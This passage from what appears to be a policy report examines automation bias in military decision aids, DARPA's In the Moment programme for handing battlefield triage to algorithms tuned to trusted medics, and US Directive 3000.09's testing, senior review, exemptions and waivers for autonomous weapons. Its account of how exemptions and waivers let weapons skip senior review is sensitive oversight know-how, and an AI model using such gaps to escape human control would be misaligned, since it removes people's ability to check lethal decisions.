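Real tools may also produce more automation bias than these experiments did, because an adviser that is often wrong keeps people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users may therefore check a tool that is right 98 times in 100 less carefully than they should.

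Neither experiment used a language model. The advice was only "friendly" or "enemy", whereas a model like Claude can supply a paragraph of plausible reasons. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures, so results from aircraft silhouettes may not apply to language models. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with serving officers and a language model whose advice is usually right but includes a few well-written wrong answers.

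### Patriot and the freedom to refuse

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly from enemy aircraft. They write that an error in an automated decision aid started a chain of human and machine failures, which the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made worse.

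The 2018 US paper draws a narrower lesson from the Patriot. It emphasises operator error and concludes that better training and closer adherence to procedures could prevent such mistakes. Closer adherence would not help if the procedures themselves were flawed. Training would surely help an operator recognise a false alarm, but if the unit habitually leaves the automation on, the operator also has to go against that habit within seconds, when hesitating might let a real missile through.

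The same paper also lists the Patriot among the weapons for which less human involvement may be more appropriate. Both points can be true, since a person is too slow for some missiles and the machine is unreliable with some aircraft. But together they show that the word "appropriate" gives little guidance on how much human involvement a weapon needs, even one that has been in use for decades.

Officers who are free to overrule a machine may do so when it is right. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. A policy that simply encouraged officers to distrust their software would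 prevent some accidents like the Patriot's but cause others like this one.

Little is known about how free officers feel to refuse a recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. This should make refusal easier in a targeting cell, because failing to strike a launcher will usually attract less attention than bombing a school. But an air-defence crew that holds fire may be killed. The aircraft experiments can't settle the question, because participants could reject the advice without consequences and had no commander waiting for an answer.

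### What reduces the bias

Some remedies have evidence behind them, while others are only plausible.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Making users verify the output themselves | Research on automation bias finds this the most effective kind of design |
| Explaining the output | Mixed: simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust |
| Telling users how well tested the tool is | It changed the cadets' behaviour but not the young civilians'; it helps only if the information is accurate |
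| Education about AI | People with the most background relied on AI less, but no experiment assigned the education at random |
| More time | Untested by itself: the harder rounds combined less time with worse images |
| Requiring a written reason for each approval | Proposed, but neither aircraft experiment tested it |

The finding on verification comes from Romeo and Conti (2025), which Kahn and colleagues cite. It fits the rest of the evidence because checking an output against another source is the only measure in the table that supplies independent information. A written reason might help if it made the analyst look again, but it might equally become a phrase that people paste in.

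The directive requires a weapon's interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Operators need all of this to run the weapon, but none of it makes them look for evidence that a target is wrong. An interface could meet every requirement while showing only the facts that support a strike.

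Another possible remedy is to have users give their own answer before they see the software's, as participants did in both aircraft experiments, although neither experiment was designed to test this. A user of a targeting tool normally sees the software's answer first, with a box already drawn around the truck. The launcher-finding tool could instead show the analyst an unmarked image and reveal its score only after the analyst has recorded a verdict. Disagreements would go to a second analyst. Nobody has shown that this works for targeting, and it would take time that the two analysts in the earlier staffing example did not have. But a division could try it in an exercise by planting some false launchers and having half its analysts answer first.

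## Delegating triage decisions to algorithms: DARPA's In the Moment programme

Most remedies for automation bias assume that somebody has time to check the software's answer. In March 2022 DARPA invited researchers to work on a case where nobody has that time. Its In the Moment programme began with battlefield triage, in which a medic short of help and supplies decides whom to treat first. *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the programme's solicitation, calls for algorithms that can make "human-off-the-loop" decisions, with no person approving or supervising them. It excludes any approach that needs a person to make the difficult choices, either in the programme's tests or in later use.

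Directive 3000.09 does not cover such an algorithm because it is not a weapon system, though it is more than a decision aid. The research is still relevant to weapons policy because DARPA was looking for a measurable reason to hand over a life-and-death decision. DARPA-funded researchers Cohn, Bixler and colleagues also suggest in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (2025) that their methods could apply to rules of engagement.

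### No right answer to test against

Engineers usually test a model by comparing its outputs with agreed answers. But experienced medics often make different triage decisions for the same casualties. For example, one might give the last unit of blood to the soldier closest to death, while another might keep it for two who are more likely to survive. Without an agreed answer, engineers can't calculate an error rate, so an official has little basis for approving the algorithm.

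The solicitation gives two examples of what the research might eventually make possible. In the first, soldiers with little medical training get triage decisions modelled on those of a group of highly experienced medics. In the second, a colonel who is a trauma surgeon runs a field hospital, and an algorithm tuned to that colonel makes the triage decisions there. The colonel would probably have to answer for those decisions, so DARPA thought the algorithm should decide as the colonel would.

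DARPA contrasted this with self-driving cars, whose makers decide in advance how much risk the car may take. That may work on roads, where the rules rarely change from day to day. But a commander's intent and the rules of engagement can change within hours, so DARPA wanted algorithms that people could adjust to a new group or a new leader.

In the Moment proposed judging an algorithm by how closely its choices match a trusted medic's, instead of by accuracy. A person might trust such an algorithm even when nobody can say which choice is right. DARPA used "trust" to mean the willingness to delegate a difficult decision, which an experimenter can observe.

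### From probes to an alignment score

Suppose a rocket has hit the airfield from the earlier example, and one medic has two casualties. The first will very probably live if the medic treats him now. The second is worse off, and treating her first might save both of them or neither. "Whom do you treat first?" is a probe, a question that experimenters ask a person or an algorithm to learn how they decide. A decision-maker attribute is a characteristic that the answers reveal, such as risk aversion.

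The reference distribution shows how common each level of an attribute is among the trusted people. The alignment score measures how closely another decision-maker matches that distribution, notionally from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (full alignment). DARPA expected the trusted group to have perhaps three to five people and did not require them to agree.

The following sum is an illustration and not the programme's own metric. Trusted medics' answers divide 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 across low, medium and high aversion to risk. An algorithm's answers divide 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The total variation distance between the two is half the sum of the absolute differences:

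½ × (|0.5 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.3

Subtracting this from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.7, which means 30 percent of the algorithm's answers would have to move to another level for the two distributions to match.

The score ignores how far off an answer is. An algorithm whose answers divide 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 also scores 0.7, although its misplaced answers are one level off and the first algorithm's are two. An algorithm that always behaved like the largest group of medics would score just 0.5. The score also compares totals without tracking which answer went with which casualty, so an algorithm could score a perfect 1 while being cautious in exactly the cases where the medics take risks. DARPA anticipated this last problem and asked for algorithms that show the same attributes as the medics in the same contexts.

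The teams that DARPA hired used several different scores. Cohn and colleagues turned each person's few answers into a smooth probability curve and compared it with the algorithm's curve using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average. For the illustration's figures, the divergence is about 0.10 (using base-2 logarithms), and subtracting it from 1 would give a score of 0.90 instead of 0.7. Both scores are valid, so a rule such as "delegate only above 0.8" is meaningful only if it specifies the formula.

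The choice of formula also affected the scores in practice. An early version represented each person's attribute as a single number, and scores clustered between about 0.3 and 0.5, even for decisions the researchers had designed to match perfectly.

DARPA set preliminary targets for the programme as a whole, which it could change later.

| Measure | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|
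| How often triage professionals prefer the aligned algorithm to a baseline that ignores the attributes | 60 percent | 85 percent in the solicitation's table, 80 percent in its text |
| Correlation between the alignment score and people's trust ratings | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| How precisely developers can tune an algorithm | To the largest cluster of trusted people | To one person |

For the first measure, the solicitation proposes showing the professionals each set of decisions without telling them whether a person or an algorithm made it. It also includes an experienced medic's decisions as a control. The 60 percent target was fairly easy, since someone choosing at random would pick the aligned algorithm half the time. The correlation in the second row is an intraclass correlation, which depends on how closely two sets of scores agree as well as on whether they rise and fall together.

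### Language models that triage like someone in particular

In June 2023 DARPA (2023) announced the teams. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would measure people's attributes, and the software company Kitware and the research institute Parallax would build the algorithms. Kitware (2023) said its contract was worth $11.5 million.

Kitware's first experiment used 62 written scenarios, each with a question and several plausible choices. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes six attributes that the scenarios tested: sticking to protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for current patients, utilitarianism, and "moral desert", which means favouring patients who behaved well. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each choice as high or low on an attribute.

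The researchers then told language models to show a high or low level of an attribute and counted how often they picked the matching choice. Without such instructions, a model gives the same answer for both targets and matches only one of them, so it averages 50 percent. Llama 2 13B, the best of the four models, reached 79.6 percent on high targets and 76.1 percent on low ones when its instructions included a definition of the attribute.

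A voting method improved accuracy further. For example, the model answered five times when told to be fair and five times when told to be unfair. Each choice gained a vote whenever the "fair" version picked it and lost one whenever the "unfair" version did. Llama's accuracy reached 83.0 percent on high targets and 86.4 percent on low ones. Falcon 7B stayed below 50 percent on both.

These results show that some models can follow a definition of an attribute, but not that a model can reproduce a real medic's decisions, because the scenarios' writers chose the labels and meant them to be obvious. The average also gives every attribute equal weight, so each of the three protocol scenarios counts as much as seven of the 21 utilitarianism scenarios.

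*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows two models' decisions side by side. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. A model without special instructions treated the thief first, while the same model instructed to value moral desert chose the other person, who had more "moral merit".

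Across the triage scenarios, the instructed language models averaged between 66 and 75 percent. A model with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 billion. Kaleido, a model built to judge how a choice relates to particular values, scored highest, at 82.6 percent, but on fairness it scored 50 percent, no better than a model that ignored the target. These were all fairly small open models, and current models would probably follow the instructions more reliably.

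Kitware later moved the final choice from the language model to a simple formula. In the method described in *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model scores every option on every attribute, and the formula picks the option whose scores are closest to the target person's profile. A reviewer can read the scores to see why the formula picked that option, and developers can switch to another person's profile without running the model again. The paper tests the method on general collections of moral questions and chatbot answers, not on triage, but Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes using it for triage in the programme's first phase.

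The formula measures distance only on the attributes in the profile, so an option that would needlessly kill a patient could be chosen if it matched the profile. In the tests, the scenarios' writers had already removed the absurd options, but a system at an airfield under fire would have to generate its own options and reject the bad ones.

According to Cohn and colleagues, the Parallax team's software instead retrieved earlier triage decisions that resembled the current case and the target person's profile, then adapted them.

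### Whether medics prefer an algorithm that decides as they do

Cohn and colleagues ran three studies over a year. In the first, ten participants' answers fell into recognisable clusters. In the second, 32 medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics rated anonymous decision-makers, some of them algorithms tuned to particular profiles. The researchers tested two attributes: how strongly someone prioritises saving the most lives, and how much weight they give to patients' quality of life afterwards. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

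The researchers thought this was partly because they had only about 12 probes for each attribute, when a good profile needed 30 to 50. They also found that participants often lacked the information to apply their own priorities. For the third study, they added an injury severity score for each patient and showed participants the options the algorithm had rejected. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for saving lives, but not for quality of life.

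They then rescored the third study using reference patterns from a larger group of people, and alignment now predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but researchers who change their scoring after a disappointing result are more likely to find an effect by chance. The third study also used only six probes per scenario, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the earlier failure came from having too few. A study with a fresh sample and a scoring method chosen in advance would show whether the effect is real.

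*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) tested 263 civilians with no medical training. Its alignment score was 1 if the decision-maker made the same choice as the participant in a similar case and 0 if it made the opposite choice. A match multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87.

Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the algorithm, but their results give this little support. The statistical terms that would show such an effect were far from significant, and even the overall drop in trust without an explanation could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.10).

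The evidence from military medics is better. For *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues recruited 75 people, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. They report results for 64. They measured whether each person favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation, favoured members of their own unit, put their own safety first, or left current patients to search for more casualties. Each participant then saw decisions by algorithms that matched these tendencies closely, matched them badly, or were not aligned to any target.

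When participants had to choose between the aligned algorithm and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time, which equals DARPA's higher target for the second phase. Alignment was much more weakly linked to trust ratings. The correlation was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. DARPA had hoped for 0.3 in the first phase. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, but the alignment score does not appear to be a good measure of how much a medic trusts a machine.

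The 85 percent figure refers to a preference between two algorithms, in a comparison where medics could not choose to keep the decision themselves. A medic could prefer the aligned algorithm every time and still be unwilling to delegate to either one. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) nevertheless describes the target as raising "the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI" from 60 to 85 percent.

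People tend to keep control when they have the option, at least on tasks other than triage. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), a study outside the programme, let participants reject an AI's help, verify its work or delegate fully. They delegated fully in only 48 of 392 trials. Even when they rated their trust in the AI as high, they kept some control 79 percent of the time.

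British researchers have repeated parts of the programme. In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with military medics in Colchester and at Brize Norton using DARPA's tools, first on desktop computers and then in virtual reality. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* gives no results, but reports that participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they had assessed was an AI.

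Concealing that the decision-maker is a machine is sensible if the aim is to isolate the effect of similarity, but a soldier in the field would know. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for moral decisions in medicine and war, and another in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI because it had no interests of its own. It is hard to guess which reaction would be stronger among medics.

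### The policy team

The programme's fourth technical area was a policy and practice team, which DARPA wanted to work alongside the engineers from the start. The team would tell the people measuring attributes which characteristics matter under department policy, help the algorithm developers interpret policies and sample rules of engagement, and provide legal, moral and ethical advice. According to I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*, which reproduces DARPA's 2022 announcement, the team would also support future department policy and concepts of operations.

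The solicitation calls one of the team's jobs "DevEthOps". The name adapts DevOps, in which the people who write software and those who run it work together and release small changes often. In DevEthOps, developers consider and test the legal, moral and ethical implications of each design choice as they make it. For a triage algorithm, they could ask before writing any code whether it should be able to favour patients from particular units, then run scenarios to see how the feature affects prisoners and civilians.

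The team's most useful product would have been a certification model for triage algorithms, in draft by the end of the second phase. It was supposed to help determine who would benefit from such an algorithm and when it would be appropriate to adopt one. DARPA insisted on specifics. If the model listed "performance" as a criterion, for instance, it would also have to recommend how to test performance and which metrics to use. With such a model, triage software could get some of the scrutiny that a weapon would get.

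DARPA also wanted two outreach events in each phase, four in all, with people from the department, other agencies, industry and universities. The events were meant to bring outside views into the research and to teach policy specialists about the technology. The team had to submit a plan at least 45 days before each event and a report within 30 days afterwards, listing the attendees and summarising the discussion.

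DARPA gave this work to the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security at the University of Maryland and to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the government on security. The Maryland laboratory dates from 2018 and has a standing research relationship with the department, according to ARLIS (2025). Neither organisation appears to have published a certification model, policy recommendations or a report on any of the events, though they may have delivered all of these to DARPA, as the solicitation specifies. The best evidence that DevEthOps works would be a design that changed because of an ethical objection, but outsiders cannot tell whether this ever happened.

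In the 2024 DARPA podcast episode *When Should Machines Decide?*, Patrick Shafto, who had taken over as programme manager, discussed the ethics work with some of the teams and their ethics advisers.

### From triage to cybersecurity

DARPA had planned to move from small-unit triage to mass-casualty triage in the second phase. Instead, when the phase began in April 2025, the programme turned to cybersecurity. According to Kitware, the aim was still to let people delegate decisions with no human in the loop, but the algorithms now had to weigh the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Kitware has been testing autonomous agents that defend simulated networks.

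The original schedule gave the second phase 18 months, so it would have ended around October 2026. DARPA has not announced an end or published final results. The programme's web page, *In the Moment*, still describes the research in the present tense. The page now refers to AI as "super intelligence", so it was presumably edited after President Trump's September order.

No unit is publicly known to use the algorithms on patients. The solicitation provided for week-long demonstrations to potential users, which DARPA called "Kobayashi Maru" events after the unwinnable test in *Star Trek*, and for an optional third phase in a field that one of those users would choose. No such user has come forward publicly. The British trials came closest to handing the algorithms over to users, but they were also experiments. Kitware has released its code for others to build on.

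McVay and colleagues suggest more modest medical uses, such as an emergency back-up or a tool that brings patients' priorities into decisions about their treatment. The second sounds more like a decision aid than a replacement for the medic.

### Is similarity a good reason to delegate?

The experiments suggest that people prefer algorithms that decide as they do, but a high delegation rate doesn't show whether that preference is wise.

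The most obvious objection is that trusted people can be wrong. DARPA's response is to focus on decisions where experts disagree and no right answer exists, so nobody can show that the expert is mistaken. But most hard triage decisions only partly fit that description. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, separates a decision into an estimate of how likely the patient is to need emergency care and a value judgment about how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to raise a false alarm. An expert can be wrong about the estimate even if the value judgment has no right answer.

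Suppose a medic thinks that missing a case of internal bleeding is nine times as bad as treating someone who doesn't need it. The medic should then treat anyone whose chance of bleeding is above 10 percent. An algorithm that weighs the two errors the same way uses the same threshold, but if it estimates a patient's chance at 5 percent when the real chance is 30 percent, it won't treat the patient. A second algorithm that weighs a miss as only four times as bad has a threshold of 20 percent. If it estimates the chance correctly, it will treat the patient and so make a better decision than the first algorithm, even though it weighs the errors differently from the medic.

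A probe may not even reveal whether somebody shares another person's values or their estimate of the probabilities. Two people can both treat the patient, one because she fears missing a case and the other because he thinks bleeding is likely. They give the same answer to that question, but their decisions could differ if the evidence changed. The study asked language models for the probability and the decision in separate queries, then worked out the values that their choices implied. DARPA's teams could separate values from probability estimates in the same way by asking their medics both questions.

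*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* makes a more general version of the argument: a rational person deciding whether to delegate weighs an AI's values against its accuracy and its "reach", the actions available to it. Delegating to an algorithm that can call a helicopter might be worthwhile even if its priorities differ slightly from the medic's. The paper finds that delegating every possible problem to an agent requires almost perfect alignment and complete trust in its beliefs. DARPA's proposal is narrower, but its alignment score measures only values.

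Some attributes are also a poor basis for triage, even if an algorithm copies them accurately. Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order in which the wounded are treated. An algorithm could break that rule if it were aligned to a medic who favours his own unit, or if it put the less badly hurt bystander ahead of the thief. Kitware's best early model was slightly better at following low targets than high ones, so the technique does not prevent someone from making a system less fair. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) notes that anyone who builds a steerable model must decide which attributes it may be steered by, and that this choice can be arbitrary.

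Cohn and colleagues acknowledge a related danger. Someone who gives great weight to quality of life might put patients with severe disabilities last, and an algorithm tuned to that person would do so consistently, perhaps across a whole hospital. They want medical doctrine to limit how far anyone can personalise such a system. This seems right. Similarity to a particular medic would then help choose only among the options that law and medicine allow.

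The experiments tested the wrong kind of similarity for one of DARPA's own examples, in which a soldier with little training is supposed to rely on an algorithm that resembles an expert. Participants trusted algorithms that resembled themselves, and the soldier and the expert may have quite different attributes. If the findings hold, the soldier will trust the expert's algorithm less than one that decides as a beginner would. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* reports a similar pattern, in which people favoured an AI's moral verdicts that matched their own beliefs. Although the paper notes that this is not always bias, because people can reasonably doubt a source that contradicts what they already have good grounds to believe, a beginner in triage often has no such grounds.

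It is also unclear whether an attribute measured in one setting will hold in another. The programme has some encouraging evidence. McVay and colleagues found that answers to written questions predicted what people did in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and their decisions about evacuation. But virtual reality doesn't reproduce the real injuries and exhaustion of combat. Cybersecurity is a bigger jump, since a preference for one's own unit has no obvious counterpart in protecting a database. The procedure for measuring people may still work there, even if these attributes don't apply.

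Extending this approach to rules of engagement would be an even bigger step. An officer's tolerance for risk when treating a wounded comrade is a poor guide to how much risk to a village that officer would accept to destroy a rocket launcher. A wrong strike also harms people who had no say in choosing whose judgment the algorithm copies.

There are also good arguments for using aligned algorithms in triage. An algorithm that nobody has aligned still has biases, but its users don't know what they are. A colonel who is accountable for a hospital's decisions has a fair claim to have them reflect the colonel's own priorities, and would probably find an algorithm aligned with those priorities easier to predict. Where no medic can reach the casualties, the alternative to an imperfect algorithm may be a frightened soldier without a medic's training.

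These replies make a decent case for preferring an aligned algorithm to an equally competent unaligned one, but they don't show that either is competent enough to work alone. None of the experiments appears to have varied an algorithm's medical skill separately from its similarity to the medic, so they don't show what medics do when the two conflict. DARPA could test this by giving some of the aligned algorithms deliberate medical errors and letting participants make the decision themselves instead of delegating it. If medics still preferred the flawed algorithm because it shared their priorities, a high alignment score would be a reason to check an algorithm's work more carefully.

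## Testing and senior approval before a weapon is fielded

Weapons testers usually have a right answer to test against, unlike DARPA's triage researchers. When a loitering munition is sent after a rocket launcher, for example, testers can count how often it dives on something else. Directive 3000.09 requires testing of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons within its scope. Some autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review before development and another before fielding.

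### Testing against an enemy who adapts

The Department of Defense directive first requires verification and validation, which establish that the hardware and software match their specification and that the specification suits the job. Engineers then look for faults in developmental testing, and troops use the weapon in realistic conditions in operational testing. Testers must also attack the weapon's software as a hacker would and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", such as a swarm bunching over one target without being designed to.

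The weapon has to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A fair trial of the munition would include an opposing team that hides the launcher under a tarpaulin, parks decoys nearby and changes its methods after watching the first few attacks. Testing only against launchers parked in the open would not show whether the munition can find one that an enemy is trying to hide.

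The limits on time and area also need testing in difficult cases. Testers could put a launcher just outside the permitted area, or let the search time run out while the munition is following a truck. In both cases the munition should break off or prompt its operator for further input. The operator's display must also show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the weapon will take by itself. Testers could check this by pausing a trial and asking the operator what the munition is about to do.

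The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" in a weapon's reliability but gives no figure for how reliable it must be. Human Rights Watch considers this phrase weaker than a duty to "ensure" reliability. The directive's glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never attacking.

Showing that a weapon meets even a modest standard takes a lot of testing. Suppose the officials would accept a munition that attacks the wrong vehicle in fewer than 1 percent of flights. Testers would need 299 flawless flights to be 95 percent confident that it met this standard. If the true error rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of no mistakes in *n* independent flights would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at that number. Fifty flawless flights would rule out, with the same confidence, only error rates above about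 6 percent.

That calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the battle. Success in desert trials is weak evidence that a weapon will work in a forest. A munition that destroys itself in each attack is also expensive to test live, so testers would have to rely heavily on simulations and on flights that stop short of impact.

More general software would make testing harder. Horowitz and Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that large language models would greatly expand the testing autonomous weapons need, and that it is not yet clear what the models would add.

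### Retesting and legal review

After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change must be tested to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. The directive favours automated tools such as simulation for this testing.

Testers must also look for new "operating states". The munition might have four: searching, tracking, attacking and breaking off. A state transition matrix records which state can lead to which. An update that let the munition go straight from searching to attacking would add no new states, but it would change the matrix, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could order new operational tests of the whole weapon.

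The directive also sensibly requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI on new data, since an enemy may repaint its launchers. But a unit that updates its munitions every week cannot repeat 299 flights for each update, so someone has to judge which changes are minor enough to skip them. The service that owns the weapon must monitor it for changes in design or surroundings that require more testing.

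Lawyers review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon that a service intends to buy or modify, including those that need no senior review. They must consider all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Their conclusion can depend on the concept of operations. For example, a munition that sometimes misidentifies timber trucks as launchers might be lawful to use over an empty desert but not beside a busy road.

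### Two rounds of approval

Senior officials review a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. For the largest programmes, formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B. Research, prototypes and early experiments do not need senior approval.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
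| Human judgment | The design allows it in the planned use | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its procedures and its training allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and concept of employment account for it | No separate check |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that developers can correct the weapon quickly |
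| Safety and security | The design minimises failures | Safeguards and a monitoring regime are in place |
| AI | Plans follow the ethical principles and the Responsible AI strategy | Use will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Before fielding, the officials must also verify that training is adequate and the controls are clear. Oddly, the second-round list has no separate entries for time, area or risk to non-targets, even though test results are available by then. The general testing rules still cover time and area, and a competent reviewer would ask about all three. But an official who followed only the second list could approve the munition without a separate finding on whether it stays inside its search area.

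An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the original approval. Adding autonomy to an existing weapon can also trigger a review. The directive does not define "substantially". Using a munition in forest when it was approved for desert would probably require a new review, while fitting a slightly better camera probably wouldn't.

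### The exemptions

Weapons intended for four kinds of use skip the senior review, though they still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary rules for buying weapons:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets (equipment, as opposed to people) for local defence, to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks. They may defend fixed installations with personnel, even from another site over a network, or platforms with people on board.
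3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets to defend operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, such as a jammer that disables drones.

The third exemption is looser than the second because it does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. A supervised gun could therefore fire at a slow patrol boat without a senior review if it were mounted on an uncrewed boat, but not if it were on a crewed ship. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), the policy researcher Zachary Kallenborn said the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be defending it. He gave the example of a supply-carrying robot dog that meets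 a tank formation and opens fire. A tank is materiel but usually has people inside, and the directive does not explain how to treat such targets.

The exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons, so a gun designed to keep firing with no means of stopping it would be unlikely to qualify. Breaking Defense therefore reads the exemption too broadly when it also suggests that a networked defence could keep firing if its link to a distant supervisor failed and nobody was on site.

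### The waiver and the working group

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The Vice Chairman or any of the three under secretaries involved may request a waiver. Although each reviewer can block a weapon, a colleague who disagrees can therefore ask for the review to be waived. The directive does not define urgent military need or set a time limit on waivers.

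The waiver does not cover the separate rules on testing and legal review. That limit matters less now that the Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory testing requirements, because separate waivers could in principle exempt a weapon from both senior approval and those requirements.

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the reviewers but does not approve weapons. The Under Secretary for Policy appoints its chair, and its members represent the three under secretaries, the General Counsel, the CDAO, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and four parts of the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving military personnel.

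It also advises developers who ask whether their weapon needs a review. Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, called it "essentially a clearing house" in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). But developers don't have to ask, and the service or agency developing the weapon is responsible for submitting it for approval. That organisation therefore judges first whether an exemption applies, and it has an interest in finding one.

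### Two weapons on the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding which weapons need a review. Two hypothetical weapons follow different paths through it. The first is a gun that automatically shoots down rockets and drones attacking a staffed airfield, watched by a soldier who can stop it. The second is the loitering munition, used without supervision.

| Question | Base-defence gun | Loitering munition |
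|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it intended only for semi-autonomous use? | No. It is new and has an automatic mode | No. It is new and selects its own targets |
| Is it a supervised anti-materiel weapon defending crewed platforms or staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks? | Yes | No. It goes looking for targets, unsupervised |
| Is it a supervised anti-materiel weapon defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels? | Not asked | No |
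| Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel? | Not asked | No. It carries a warhead |
| Is senior review required? | No | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| Outcome | Proceed under the ordinary acquisition rules | Proceed at each stage only if the officials approve; otherwise do not develop or field it |

Whether the gun needs a senior review depends on how the base uses it. It would need one if the commander wanted it to fire automatically at people climbing the fence, because people are not materiel. An identical gun guarding an unstaffed radar station would also need one, because the second exemption requires personnel at the installation and the third covers vehicles and vessels but not buildings. The directive thus makes it easier to protect an uncrewed vessel than an unstaffed radar station, for no obvious reason.

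The first set of reviewers would want to know how the munition distinguishes a launcher from a logging truck and what it does when its fuel runs low. Suppose they approve it, the tests go well, and the second set approves it for use against launchers in open country. A year later, the service wants to add fuel tankers to the munition's targets. The service then works through the chart again from the top, and if the new targets differ substantially from the old, the munition goes through both reviews again.

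### What the public knows about the reviews

The department has not publicly identified any weapon that passed a senior review, failed one or received a waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. The publication inferred that either no weapon had met the conditions for review or the department had waived it. The first seems more likely, since older defensive weapons were exempt and many newer systems were still experimental.

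Officials have since become less forthcoming. In August 2023, a senior expert at the department told DefenseScoop that the process under the revised directive had started but the details were classified. A spokesperson would not comment on any particular weapon. That November, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

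An earlier Congressional Research Service primer said the United States was "not known" to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. The March 2026 version instead says that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing or has developed them. The new wording may reflect caution rather than new information. At most, the public record shows that some form of review was under way by August 2023.

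### Cuts to the test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, before Hegseth ordered cuts in May 2025, according to DefenseScoop. The order left room for about half that number. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and wrote that redundant functions were affecting the department's ability to deploy weapons quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The order also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

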